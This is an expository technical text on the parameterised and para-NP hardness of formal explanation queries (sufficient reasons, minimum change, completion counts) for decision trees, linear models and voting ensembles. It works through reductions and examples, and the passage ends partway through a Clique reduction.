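# Parameterised and para-NP hardness of explanation queries for ensembles and other many-part models

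## Explanation queries and voting ensembles

A machine-learning classifier takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a class, such as "refuse". The applicant, and whoever has to justify the refusal, may want to know why the model returned that class. Explainable AI tries to answer such questions, and one branch of it, formal explanation, seeks answers with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers in this branch start from an explanation query, which is a precisely defined computational question about why a model gave a certain output on a certain input. An example is the question of which entries on the application are enough to force a refusal, whatever the other entries contain.

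Some explanation queries take a computer little longer than reading the model. For others, every known method may take roughly twice as long with each added feature. Queries about ensembles, which decide by a vote among smaller models, are mostly hard, and researchers usually describe them as NP-hard. That label doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from the number of members, their size or their type. Parameterised complexity theory separates these causes. It calls a query para-NP-hard if the query stays NP-hard even when a chosen quantity, such as the number of members, is a small constant. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, point to the right to an explanation under the EU AI Act and argue that how hard explanations are to compute may determine whether such rules are feasible.

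### The queries

In the usual setting, an input x gives each feature the value 0 or 1, and a classifier f outputs f(x), which is also 0 or 1. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) keeps to this setting for readability and states that its findings extend to real-valued features and to more than two classes. The hardness results in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) carry over to any number of classes, but the paper leaves open whether its algorithms for ensembles do.

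Let S be a set of features, and write (x_S; z) for the input that agrees with x on S and with another input z everywhere else. S is a sufficient reason for the output of f at x if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z. It is a contrastive reason if f(z_S; x) ≠ f(x) for at least one z, meaning that changing only features in S can change the output. S is therefore a contrastive reason exactly when the features outside S are not a sufficient reason.

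- Check Sufficient Reason (CSR): given f, x and a set S, decide whether S is a sufficient reason.
- Minimum Sufficient Reason (MSR): given f, x and a number d, decide whether a sufficient reason of at most d features exists.
- Minimum Change Required (MCR): given f, x and a number d, decide whether changing at most d features can change the output.
- Count Completions (CC): given f, x and a set S, compute the share of settings of the features outside S that keep the output at f(x).

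Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, illustrate the last three with an imaginary journal whose software has just rejected a paper. If the editor replies that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got it in, that is an answer to MCR. If the reply is that any paper over ten pages in type below 11 points fails regardless of content, the editor has named a sufficient reason. And if the journal takes one in twenty of the papers that never cite it, that figure is a completion count. (Their own CC returns the number of completions with output 1. Dividing by the number of all completions gives the share, or one minus the share where f(x) is 0.)

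MSR and MCR are yes/no questions with a budget d, the usual form in complexity theory. This form loses little. Anyone who can answer the yes/no question quickly can find the minimum by raising d step by step until the answer is yes, and if the yes/no question is hard, finding the minimum is hard too. A fifth query, SHAP, is to compute the exact Shapley value of one feature for one prediction, a score that averages what the feature contributes when it joins different sets of the other features.

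A sufficient reason is also called an abductive explanation, the term Ordyniak and colleagues prefer, or, in logic, an implicant. Contrastive reasons are also called contrastive explanations or necessary reasons. Artelt and colleagues link the queries to counterfactual and semifactual explanations, terms that are more common outside the formal branch. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the output, and MCR is its yes/no form when the size of the change is the number of changed features. Semifactual explanations have the form "even if this had been different, the outcome would have been the same". MSR is one way to model them, though no formalisation is generally accepted.

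### One linear rule worked through

Suppose a rule with four features a, b, c and d outputs 1 when 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6. In this example, d is a feature, not the budget. When all four features are 1, the sum is 11, so the output is 1.

All the weights are positive, so the sum is lowest when every feature outside S drops to 0. S is therefore a sufficient reason if its own weights add up to at least 6. Sorting the weights gives the smallest such set. The heaviest feature, a, has weight 5, so no single feature is enough. The two heaviest, a and b, add up to 8, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features, and {a, b} is one of that size.

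The same order gives the smallest number of changes that flips the output. Setting a to 0 leaves 6, which is still enough, and no other single change removes more. Setting both a and b to 0 leaves 3, which is not enough, so two changes are needed. The smallest sufficient reason also has two features, but this match depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 7, changing a alone would flip the output, while the smallest sufficient reason would still need two features.

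If only a is held at 1, the other three features have eight settings, and 3b + 2c + d must be at least 1. This holds in every setting except the one where all three are 0, so the completion share is 7/8.

The set {b, c, d} is also a sufficient reason in this example, since 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and it stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call such a set subset-minimal, and reserve "cardinally minimal" for a sufficient reason of the smallest possible size. Every smallest reason is subset-minimal, but {b, c, d} shows that the converse fails. Finding a subset-minimal reason often takes much less computation. One procedure starts with all features, tries discarding each in turn, and restores a feature if the set without it fails the CSR check. If it discards a first, it ends at {b, c, d}; if it discards d and then c, it ends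 at {a, b}. The procedure needs only one check per feature, but depending on the order, it may not find a smallest reason.

Weights can also be negative, and features can be 0 in the input. Barceló and colleagues handle both by giving each feature an importance, which is its weight if the feature is 1 and minus its weight if the feature is 0. When the output is 1, a feature's importance is the amount the sum drops if that feature changes. With weights 3, −5 and −2 and the input 1, 0, 1, the importances are 3, 5 and −2, so the second feature is the most important. For MCR with a budget of two, the algorithm changes the two most important features, leaving out any whose importance is not positive, and checks whether the output flips. No other change to at most two features could lower the sum further. For MSR, it holds the most important features fixed, gives every other feature whichever value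 makes the sum lower, and checks whether the output stays 1. This is optimal by an exchange argument. Swapping a held feature for a more important one never lowers the sum that the set guarantees, so if any set of a given size is sufficient, the top-ranked set of that size is too. When the output is 0, the same method works with the signs reversed. Sorting the features dominates the running time.

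Sorting the weights does not give the completion share, because fifty free features have about 10^15 settings and the ranking does not determine how many of them reach the threshold. The share is still useful because sufficient reasons are all-or-nothing. Bassan and colleagues (2026) report the common complaint that strict reasons are too large to be informative, and describe the usual remedy, which is to accept S once the share reaches some level below 1. At a level of 0.85, feature a alone would be accepted in the example.

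Under the softer standard, however, holding one more feature fixed can lower the share of inputs that give the same output. For example, suppose a rule on two binary features outputs 1 when y − x is at least 0, and the input to explain is x = y = 1. With both features free, three of the four inputs give 1, but with x held at 1, only one of two does. Discarding features one at a time therefore no longer guarantees a subset-minimal result, since a set can fail the test while a smaller set inside it passes.

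### Majority and weighted votes

An ensemble consists of k members, each a classifier on the same features, and a rule for combining their outputs. It does not matter how the members were trained, because the queries concern the finished model.

In majority voting, each member of the ensemble has one vote. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, work this way. Definitions differ on ties. Bassan and colleagues (2025) let the ensemble output 1 when at least ⌈k/2⌉ of its k members do, so an even split counts as class 1. Ordyniak and colleagues, and Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) in the extended first part of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, require strictly more than half for either class, so an even split yields no class. The two rules agree when the number of members is odd. With two members, the ensemble outputs 1 under the first rule if either member does, but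 under the second it has an output only if both agree. Any hardness claim about exactly two members therefore has to be read with its tie rule.

In weighted voting, each member has a weight, and the ensemble outputs 1 when the weighted sum of the votes is at least 0. Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost and AdaBoost are examples. Bassan and colleagues (2025) print this rule with votes of 0 and 1 and no threshold, which cannot be quite what they mean, since with positive weights the sum would never fall below 0. Counting a vote for class 0 as −1, or adding a threshold, fixes the rule. With votes of −1 and +1, equal weights reproduce the majority vote, including ties, so hardness for majority voting carries over to weighted voting, and an algorithm for weighted voting also handles majority voting.

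Pooling explanations of an ensemble's members can include features that are irrelevant to the ensemble's output, as a three-member majority vote shows. Let the first member output 1 exactly when x is 1, the second when x is 0, and the third when y is 1. The first two always cancel, so the ensemble's output is y. At x = y = 1, the members on the winning side have the sufficient reasons {x} and {y}, but {y} alone suffices for the ensemble, and x is irrelevant to it. The cancellation is easy to see with three members, but finding it among hundreds of trees over shared features requires a search.

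### Complexity classes, query by query

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the running time grows with the size of the input, which here includes the full description of the model. A problem is in P, or polynomial time, if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a fixed power of that size. MCR for one linear model is in P because the sorting method solves it in polynomial time.

NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In MCR, for example, the proof that d changes can flip an output is the changed input, which can be checked by counting the differences and running the model on it. Finding that input may be harder. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most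 researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

Barceló and colleagues prove MCR NP-complete for neural networks by a reduction from Vertex Cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some d vertices of a graph touch every edge. Their network has one input feature per vertex and outputs 1 exactly when every edge has at least one endpoint set to 1. When all features are 0, the output is 0, assuming the graph has at least one edge. Changing at most d features can turn the output to 1 exactly when d vertices can touch every edge, so a fast algorithm for MCR would give a fast algorithm for Vertex Cover.

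For a problem in coNP, "no" answers have short proofs. In CSR, a single setting of the free features that changes the output refutes the claim that S is a sufficient reason, but confirming the claim may require checking every setting. When S is empty, the query amounts to deciding whether the model gives the same output on every input. For a logical formula, this is essentially the problem of recognising a tautology, which is coNP-complete.

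MSR combines the two difficulties. A set of d features is a short proof that a small sufficient reason exists, but checking that proof means answering a CSR question. The whole query has the form "there is a set of features such that, for all settings of the other features, the output stays the same". Problems of this form, with a quick check at the core, make up the class Sigma-2. When CSR is easy, MSR is in NP, because the proposed set can then be checked quickly.

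CC needs a different kind of class because its answer is a number. #P contains the problems of counting how many short proofs an instance of an NP problem has, and CC fits this form if we count the settings that keep the output and do the division afterwards. A method for CC also answers CSR, because S is a sufficient reason exactly when the share is 1. Complexity theorists generally regard #P as harder than Sigma-2, although technically #P contains counting problems and Sigma-2 contains yes/no problems.

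For single models, Barceló and colleagues place the queries as follows.

| Query | One decision tree | One linear model | One neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | P | P | coNP-complete |
| MCR | P | P | NP-complete |
| MSR | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-complete |
| CC | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

### Computational interpretability

The table comes from a proposed definition of "interpretable". Practitioners have long said that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but without a definition that would make the claim testable. Barceló and colleagues suggested comparing model classes by the computational complexity of explaining them. For a given query, one model class is strictly more interpretable than another if the query lies in some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. Bassan, Amir and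 Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, summarise the idea without the comparison, calling a model interpretable if an explanation can be computed efficiently and uninterpretable if the computation is intractable.

The folklore about neural networks mostly holds by this measure, under the usual assumptions about the complexity classes. All four queries are easier for decision trees than for networks, and all except CC are easier for linear models than for networks. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since MSR is easier for linear models and CC is easier for trees. A model is therefore interpretable in this sense only with respect to a query. Bassan and colleagues (2025) apply the same measure to ensembles and ask how much harder each query is for a voting ensemble than for a single member.

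Barceló and colleagues do not offer this as the definitive notion of interpretability, and they note that most definitions in the literature refer to human judgement. A model can be interpretable by either standard and not by the other. A linear model with ten thousand features is easy to explain by the sorting method, but its smallest sufficient reason may have several thousand entries, too many for an applicant to read. A neural network with ten yes/no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a laptop can answer any of the queries about it by trying them all, even though its weights mean nothing to a human reader. Complexity classes describe how the worst case grows as models get larger, so they don't determine how long a query about one particular model will take.

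## NP-hardness and para-NP-hardness

An NP-hardness result covers all instances of a query together, so it doesn't show which instances cause the hardness or why. Three decision trees with 10,000 nodes each have about the same total size as 10,000 trees with three nodes each, so a running time that depends only on total size is about the same for both ensembles. In their study of ensembles, Bassan and colleagues give the example of MCR, which is in P for one decision tree and NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. These results don't show whether the hardness comes from the number of trees or their size.

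Classical complexity classes can rank problems in the wrong order for practical purposes. *Lecture 4* (Grabmayer, 2026) compares database search with hardware and software verification. Answering a conjunctive query, a common kind of database search, is NP-complete. Checking whether a model of a system satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard, since PSPACE (the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) contains NP. In practice the query or formula has a small length k, and the database or system has a large size n. The database method takes about n^k steps and the verification method about k · 2^(2k) · n. For k = 5 and n = 1,000,000, that is 10^30 steps for the database method and about five billion for the verification method.

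### Fixed-parameter tractability

A parameterised problem is a yes/no problem in which every instance comes with a number k, the parameter. Flum and Grohe, in *Parameterized Complexity and Subexponential Time*, require only that k be computable from the instance in polynomial time. The parameter can be a budget in the question, such as d in MCR, or a property of the input that the question doesn't mention, such as the number of members in an ensemble. To use several parameters at once, researchers add them up. All instances with the same value of k form a slice of the problem, and each slice is an ordinary problem with no parameter.

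A parameterised problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where k is the parameter and n is the instance size. The function f can be any computable function, however fast it grows, but the exponent c must be the same for every k.

Vertex Cover, the problem of finding k vertices that touch every edge, is FPT although it is NP-complete. The algorithm picks any remaining edge. At least one end of that edge must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries both, each time deleting the chosen vertex with its edges and continuing with k − 1 vertices left to choose. When none are left to choose, either no edges remain and the algorithm has found a cover, or that sequence of choices has failed. There are at most 2^k sequences, and each choice takes at most one pass over the graph, so the running time is roughly 2^k · n. Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues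 describe a version that picks a vertex instead of an edge. Either the vertex is in the cover or all its neighbours are, and if it has several neighbours, the second option leaves fewer vertices to choose.

### Clique, reductions and the W-hierarchy

A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge. One can find a clique of size k by trying every set of k vertices, which takes about n^k steps. For each fixed k this is polynomial, but the exponent grows with k. XP is the class of problems that, like this one, can be solved in time n^(f(k)). Every FPT problem is in XP, and some problems in XP are provably not FPT.

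Nobody has found an FPT algorithm for Clique. The evidence that none exists comes from reductions, as it does for NP-hardness. An fpt-reduction turns an instance with parameter k into an instance of another problem with the same answer. Unlike the reductions used for NP-hardness, it may take time f(k) · n^c, and it must keep the new parameter below a bound that depends only on k.

Many ordinary reductions fail the condition on the new parameter. A set of vertices is independent if no two of them share an edge, which is true exactly when the remaining vertices form a vertex cover. A graph with 1,000 vertices therefore has an independent set of size 10 exactly when it has a vertex cover of size 990. This reduction takes polynomial time, but the fast algorithm for Vertex Cover now needs up to 2^990 lines of choices. Grabmayer uses this pair of problems as his example of a reduction that is not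 an fpt-reduction. The reduction from Independent Set to Clique is an fpt-reduction, because swapping edges and non-edges turns independent sets into cliques of the same size.

The W-hierarchy classifies problems that seem to lie outside FPT. Its classes are defined using the problem of whether a Boolean circuit can output "true" when exactly k of its input variables are true. A problem is in W[1] if it fpt-reduces to this one for circuits of bounded depth in which every path from input to output passes through at most one large gate (a gate with more than two inputs). Clique is in W[1] because it can be written as such a circuit, with one variable per vertex. For each pair of vertices without an edge between them, the circuit checks that at least one of their variables is false. Each check needs only small gates, and one large AND gate combines the checks.

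W[2] allows a path to pass through two large gates, and W[P] allows any circuit. Dominating Set asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. It needs two large gates because the condition "this vertex or one of its neighbours is chosen" is a large OR that must hold for every vertex. Clique and Independent Set are W[1]-complete, and Dominating Set is W[2]-complete. The prefix "co" swaps the yes and no answers, so coW[1] contains the problem of deciding that a graph has no clique of size k. #W[1] is the counting version of W[1], and counting cliques of size k is a typical member.

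A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] fpt-reduces to it. De Haan and Szeider (2017) note in *Parameterized Complexity Classes Beyond Para-NP* that an FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would make it possible to solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, in 2^(o(n)) time, where n is the number of variables. Most researchers think such a subexponential algorithm is impossible.

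The reduction from Vertex Cover to MCR in the previous section sets the budget d equal to the size of the cover, so it is an fpt-reduction. But Vertex Cover is FPT, so the reduction leaves open whether a small budget makes MCR easy for neural networks. If the network instead outputs 1 when each vertex either is set to 1 or has a neighbour set to 1, the same argument gives a reduction from Dominating Set. MCR for neural networks is therefore W[2]-hard with d as the parameter.

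### How fast the costs grow

The following step counts compare an FPT algorithm that takes 2^k · n steps with an XP algorithm that takes n^k steps, on an instance of size n = 1,000.

| k | 2^k · n | n^k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 10^6 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 10^9 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 10^15 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 10^30 |
| 20 | about 1 billion | 10^60 |

At a billion steps a second and k = 10, the FPT algorithm finishes in about a millisecond, and the XP algorithm takes some 30 trillion years. The figure n^k overstates the work of exhaustive search, because 1,000 vertices have only about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten, but checking one set per step would still take about eight million years. De Haan and Szeider remark that n^k can be impractical as soon as k exceeds 3, which is consistent with the table, where k = 3 takes a second and k = 5 takes more than eleven days.

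If n doubles while k stays at 10, the FPT algorithm takes twice as long and the XP algorithm takes 1,024 times as long.

An FPT algorithm isn't necessarily fast, because the definition doesn't limit how quickly f grows. An algorithm that takes 2^(2^k) · n steps is FPT, but at k = 10 the first factor is 2^1024, or about 10^308. When researchers prove a query FPT, it is therefore worth checking how fast f grows.

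### Hardness at a constant

The task in Graph Colouring is to give each vertex one of k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. This is easy with two colours, because the colour of one vertex determines the colours of all vertices connected to it. With three colours the problem is NP-complete, so fixing the number of colours at three does not give a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Trying every way to assign three colours to 1,000 vertices would take about 10^477 attempts. Much better methods exist, but all known ones take exponential time in the worst case.

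Graph Colouring is the standard example of a para-NP-hard problem. *Describing parameterized complexity classes* (Flum and Grohe, 2003) introduced the general idea of attaching a parameterised class para-K to each classical class K. A problem is in para-K if it is in K after a precomputation that uses only the parameter. Para-P is FPT. Para-NP contains the problems that a nondeterministic algorithm, one that may guess a short proof and then check it, can solve in time f(k) · n^c.

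A problem is para-NP-hard if every problem in para-NP fpt-reduces to it. In *A Parameterized Complexity View on Description Logic Reasoning*, de Haan (2018) gives a sufficient condition, which he credits to Flum and Grohe. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is already NP-hard on finitely many values of the parameter. If it is NP-hard at k = 3, for example, a reduction can send every instance of a para-NP problem to an instance with k = 3, and a constant meets the condition on the new parameter. Grabmayer adds the converse, that a nontrivial problem in para-NP is para-NP-complete only if finitely many of its slices together are NP-complete.

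A para-NP-hard problem cannot be in XP unless P = NP. Suppose a query is NP-hard at k = c, and an XP algorithm solves it in time n^(f(k)). On instances with k = c, the algorithm takes time n^(f(c)), which is polynomial because f(c) is a constant. The algorithm would then solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. If the hardness requires instances with several values of k, the largest exponent bounds the running time. Every FPT problem is in XP, so the argument also rules out FPT.

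Clique is also NP-complete, but this argument does not apply to it because none of its slices is hard. It is NP-hard only when k can grow with the instance. W[1]-hardness and para-NP-hardness therefore have different consequences for a query. If a query is W[1]-hard but in XP, a small enough parameter still helps, though perhaps only up to three or four. For a para-NP-hard query, limiting the parameter alone gives no polynomial bound on running time once the parameter reaches the constant where the hardness begins.

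That constant is usually a threshold above which the problem stays hard. Adding a new vertex joined to all the others raises the number of colours a graph needs by one, so colouring is hard for every k from three upwards. Similarly, adding one member that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs 1 never changes the outcome of a majority vote, so a query that is hard for two members is also hard for four, six and so on.

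### Two looser descriptions

The two main papers on ensembles describe para-NP differently. Ordyniak and colleagues, in the extended version of their paper, define it as the class of problems that are in NP whenever the parameter is a constant. Taken literally, this class is larger than Flum and Grohe's, because the short proofs could have length n^k, with an exponent that grows with the parameter. It is close to XNP, the nondeterministic counterpart of XP, which de Haan and Szeider define as the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm solves in time n^(f(k)).

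Bassan and colleagues describe only when a problem is para-NP-hard, and they state that XP is strictly contained in para-NP if P ≠ NP. This is true if para-NP means the larger class of problems that are in NP at every constant k. Every XP problem is in P at each constant k, and therefore in NP, while Graph Colouring is in the larger class but not in XP. We can't rely on this containment under the standard definition of para-NP, because the exponent in an XP algorithm's running time may grow with k, which para-NP doesn't allow. Grabmayer draws XP and para-NP as two overlapping regions with FPT in the overlap, and de Haan places the whole W-hierarchy up to W[P] in both.

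The hardness results in the two papers don't depend on which definition is used. They show that a query is hard at some constant parameter value, and the proof above then rules out membership in XP.

### Queries outside NP

CSR, MSR and CC require parameterised versions of classes other than NP, which are defined in the same way. A query is para-coNP-hard if it is coNP-hard at some constant value of the parameter, and para-Sigma-2-hard or para-#P-hard if it is Sigma-2-hard or #P-hard there. If the parameter k is the number of members, a single model is an ensemble with k = 1, so some examples follow directly from the table for single models in the previous section. CSR is para-coNP-hard and MSR is para-Sigma-2-hard for ensembles of neural networks, and CC is para-#P-hard for ensembles of linear models. An XP algorithm for any of these would again give P = NP.

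Membership in para-NP can be useful for a query that is harder than NP without the parameter. *Backdoors to Normality for Disjunctive Logic Programs* (2013) explains that a para-NP-completeness result shows no improvement for a problem already in NP, but for a Sigma-2-complete problem it shows that the parameter lowers the complexity from Sigma-2 to NP. An fpt-reduction can then translate the query into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, and a SAT solver can be run on the result. De Haan and Szeider report that SAT solvers routinely solve instances with hundreds of thousands of variables, but caution that, unlike FPT algorithms, they have no good worst-case guarantee.

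A para-Sigma-2-hard query has no such translation unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with P, NP and Sigma-2, and most researchers believe that they are all different. Under the same assumption, a para-Sigma-2-hard query is not in XNP either. When k is constant, a nondeterministic algorithm with running time n^(f(k)) is an ordinary NP algorithm, so a para-Sigma-2-hard problem in XNP would make NP and Sigma-2 equal. MSR for a fixed number of decision trees is in XNP, and Bassan and colleagues treat this as a real advantage over linear models, for which MSR is para-Sigma-2-hard.

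Some queries fall between para-NP and para-Sigma-2. One example is MSR with the budget d as the parameter. For a fixed d, there are about n^d sets of features to try, and checking each set is a CSR query, so every slice is in coNP. This holds even for neural networks, for which MSR is Sigma-2-complete when d is not fixed. De Haan and Szeider introduced the class Σ₂ᵖ[k∗] for problems of this form. Their example is deciding whether k literals can be deleted from a formula without changing its meaning. There are about n^k ways to choose the literals, and for each choice, up to 2^n variable assignments to compare. If NP and coNP differ, this class differs from both para-NP and para-Sigma-2.

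### One query under several parameters

Whether a problem is para-NP-hard depends on the parameter. Flum and Grohe show this with circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n variables makes a circuit of size m output "true". Trying all settings takes about 2^n · m steps, so the problem is FPT if n is the parameter. If the parameter is instead set to 1 for every circuit, the only slice is the original NP-complete problem, so the parameterised version is para-NP-complete.

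They also consider the same question about the circuit with a parameter between these two, k = n / log m, rounded up. There are then at most k · log m variables, so trying every setting takes about 2^(k · log m) = m^k rounds, and the problem is in XP. An FPT algorithm for it would solve all circuits in less than exponential time in n, which few researchers expect to be possible.

Explanation queries behave in the same way. For CSR on a voting ensemble of decision trees, the labels are as follows.

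| Parameter | Label for CSR |
|---|---|
| Number of features | FPT |
| Number of trees | coW[1]-complete, and so in XP |
| Size of the largest tree | para-coNP-complete |
| Number of trees plus size of the largest tree | FPT |

Bassan and colleagues report the labels for the number of trees and for the size of the largest tree. The two FPT entries follow from simple counting. With n features, there are at most 2^n inputs to try. If there are k trees, each of size at most s, they use at most k · s different features. All other features are irrelevant, so at most 2^(k · s) settings need checking.

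The table also applies to the two kinds of ensemble from the start of this section, a few large trees and many small ones. Fixing the number of trees at three gives a polynomial bound, even if each tree has 10,000 nodes. If the number of trees can grow, capping their size gives no polynomial bound when the cap is at or above some constant. A cap of three nodes is too small for this hardness, because a tree with three nodes tests only one feature. A vote among such trees is therefore a linear model, for which CSR is in P. The type of member also matters. If the members are linear models instead of trees, CSR is para-coNP-complete in the number of members, with hardness starting at two.

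### Small parameters and small inputs

When a problem is NP-hard for two members, the parameter is fixed at two but the input can be arbitrarily large, so the result does not mean that small problems are hard. If CSR is hard for ensembles of two linear models, the hard cases are pairs of models with more and more features and larger and larger weights.

Explanation queries for an ensemble with two members and 20 features can be answered by brute force. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) inputs, and a computer can run both members on all of them in a moment, then read the answers to CSR, MCR and CC from the list of outputs. MSR takes more work because any of the 2^20 sets of features might be a sufficient reason. Checking a set of s features requires up to 2^(20 − s) look-ups, one for each setting of the other features. Over all sets, that makes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, look-ups, which a laptop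 can still manage. With 60 features, the list of outputs alone would have about 10^18 entries.

Para-NP-hardness also does not specify a number of features at which computation becomes impractical. A fast algorithm could handle any finite set of instances by storing the answers.

A favourable parameterised classification does not guarantee that a query is practical to answer for models in use. CSR is in XP with the number of trees k as the parameter, so it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, but the exponent can grow with k. A random forest often has a hundred trees or more, and an algorithm with an exponent of one hundred is of no practical help.

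## Why a vote among very small models is hard to explain

Suppose every member of an ensemble has at most some small constant size, while the number of members can grow without limit. The parameter is then the size of the largest member. Bassan and colleagues compare one model with an ensemble of such models and conclude that capping member size doesn't keep explanations easy to compute, even though anyone could read a single member at a glance.

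| Query | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | P | P | coNP-complete |
| MCR | P | P | NP-complete |
| MSR | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-complete |

MSR on linear models has the biggest jump, from P past NP to Sigma-2. According to Bassan and colleagues, the last column stays the same when all members have constant size, so with member size as the parameter, CSR is para-coNP-complete, MCR is para-NP-complete and MSR is para-Sigma-2-complete. The result covers trees, linear models and neural networks, and CC and SHAP are hard in the same setting. Ordyniak and colleagues had already proved the CSR and MCR results for majority-voting trees in 2024. Bassan and colleagues add MSR, the other member types and weighted votes, and attribute the hardness to the voting rather than to the size of the members.

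### Turning a formula into a vote

The basic proof builds an ensemble from a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning an OR of m conditions. Each condition requires a few features to have certain values, for example "a is 1, b is 0 and c is 1".

Each condition becomes one member, which votes yes (outputs 1) exactly when the condition holds. The member can be a decision tree that tests a, b and c in turn, with a single path leading to 1. It can also be a linear model with weight 1 on each feature that must be 1, weight −1 on each feature that must be 0, and a threshold equal to the number of features that must be 1. For the condition above, the rule is a − b + c ≥ 2. All other weights are 0, so the model is small if we count only the non-zero ones.

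A majority vote among these m members would not compute the OR, because a single yes among many members is a minority. The construction therefore adds m − 1 members that always vote yes. If at least one condition holds, there are at least m yes votes, and the ensemble outputs 1. If no condition holds, there are only m − 1 yes votes, and it outputs 0. Ties can't occur because the total number of members, 2m − 1, is odd. Bassan and colleagues adapted this construction from a 2021 proof by Izza and Marques-Silva about random forests, and showed that it works for any type of member that can represent a single condition.

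The ensemble now agrees with the formula on every input. If an input satisfies one of the conditions, the output is 1, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula is always true. Recognising formulas that are always true is coNP-complete even if each condition involves at most three features. CSR is therefore coNP-hard for ensembles whose members test at most three features each.

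The formula "(x and y) or (not x) or (not y)" has three conditions, so its ensemble has one member for each condition and two that always vote yes. A majority is three votes out of five. Without the last condition, the formula is "(x and y) or (not x)", and the ensemble has two members for the conditions and one that always votes yes. A majority is then two votes out of three.

| x | y | Yes votes with three conditions (3 needed) | Yes votes with two conditions (2 needed) |
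|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first ensemble outputs 1 on all four inputs, so the empty set is a sufficient reason and no change can flip the output. The second ensemble outputs 0 when x is 1 and y is 0, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason at x = y = 1. The smallest sufficient reason there is {y}, and changing y alone flips the output.

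Each member's condition on three different features holds on exactly one eighth of all inputs, so each member is easy to describe by itself. It is hard to determine whether the members together cover every input, because that depends on how their eighths overlap. An uncovered input violates every condition, and finding one is the 3SAT problem.

MCR is hard by the same construction. As with neural networks, the proof reduces from Vertex Cover, and here each member needs only two features. Each vertex of a graph becomes a feature, and each edge becomes a member that votes yes when both ends of the edge are 0. With the extra yes-voters, the ensemble outputs 1 as long as some edge has both ends at 0. From the all-zero input, changing at most d features can flip the output exactly when some set of at most d vertices touches every edge.

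For a triangle with vertices a, b and c, the ensemble has three edge members and two extra members that always vote yes. At the start, all five vote yes. Changing a to 1 switches two edge members to no, but the remaining three yes votes are still a majority. Changing b as well leaves only two yes votes, so the output flips after two changes. Two is also the smallest number of vertices that touch all the triangle's edges.

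### The boundary between one feature and two

"Constant size" does not specify how small the members can be before the hardness disappears. It disappears when each member tests only one feature, as noted earlier for trees with three nodes.

When features are yes/no and each member tests only one, a majority vote is equivalent to a single linear model. Each member can only copy its feature, reverse it or ignore it, so the number of yes votes is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Suppose three members copy a, one copies b and one reverses c. The number of yes votes is 3a + b + (1 − c), and a majority is three, so the ensemble outputs 1 when 3a + b − c ≥ 2. The sorting method therefore answers CSR, MCR and MSR for these ensembles in polynomial time. Voting weights only change the coefficients, so the same holds for weighted votes.

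The derivation extends to numerical features. One member might test whether income is above 30,000, and another whether it is above 50,000. The total is no longer linear in income, but it is still a sum of separate contributions from each feature. We can find the worst case for the free features by minimising each contribution separately. We can rank the features by how far their contributions could fall to find the smallest sufficient reason or the smallest change. Boosted ensembles sometimes consist entirely of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. For these ensembles, the three queries are easy however many stumps there are.

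The Vertex Cover construction shows that MCR is already NP-hard with two features per member. The OR construction can't show the same for CSR, because CSR is easy for every ensemble built that way. An input that violates every condition in an OR of two-feature conditions is a solution to a 2-SAT problem, which fast algorithms can solve. Holding some features fixed only shortens the conditions, so the problem remains 2-SAT.

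Ordyniak and colleagues get around this, in the extended version of their paper, by making the number of votes matter. They reduce from Clique, in a version where the vertices have colours, but the same votes work for the ordinary problem. Take a graph with n vertices in which r pairs of vertices have no edge between them, and assume that r is at least 1. The ensemble has one feature per vertex, which is 1 if the vertex is chosen, and the following members:

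- for each pair without an edge, n identical members that vote no if both vertices are chosen and yes otherwise;
- for each vertex, one member that votes yes if that vertex is chosen and no otherwise;
- nr − n + 2k − 1 members that always vote no.

The ensemble has 2nr + 2k − 1 members, so a majority is nr + k. If the chosen vertices form a clique, all nr members for the pairs vote yes, and each chosen vertex adds one more vote. The ensemble then outputs 1 exactly when the clique has at least k vertices. If two chosen vertices have no edge between them, at least n of the pair members vote no. There are only n vertex members, so even if they all vote yes, the total is at most nr, which is short of a majority.

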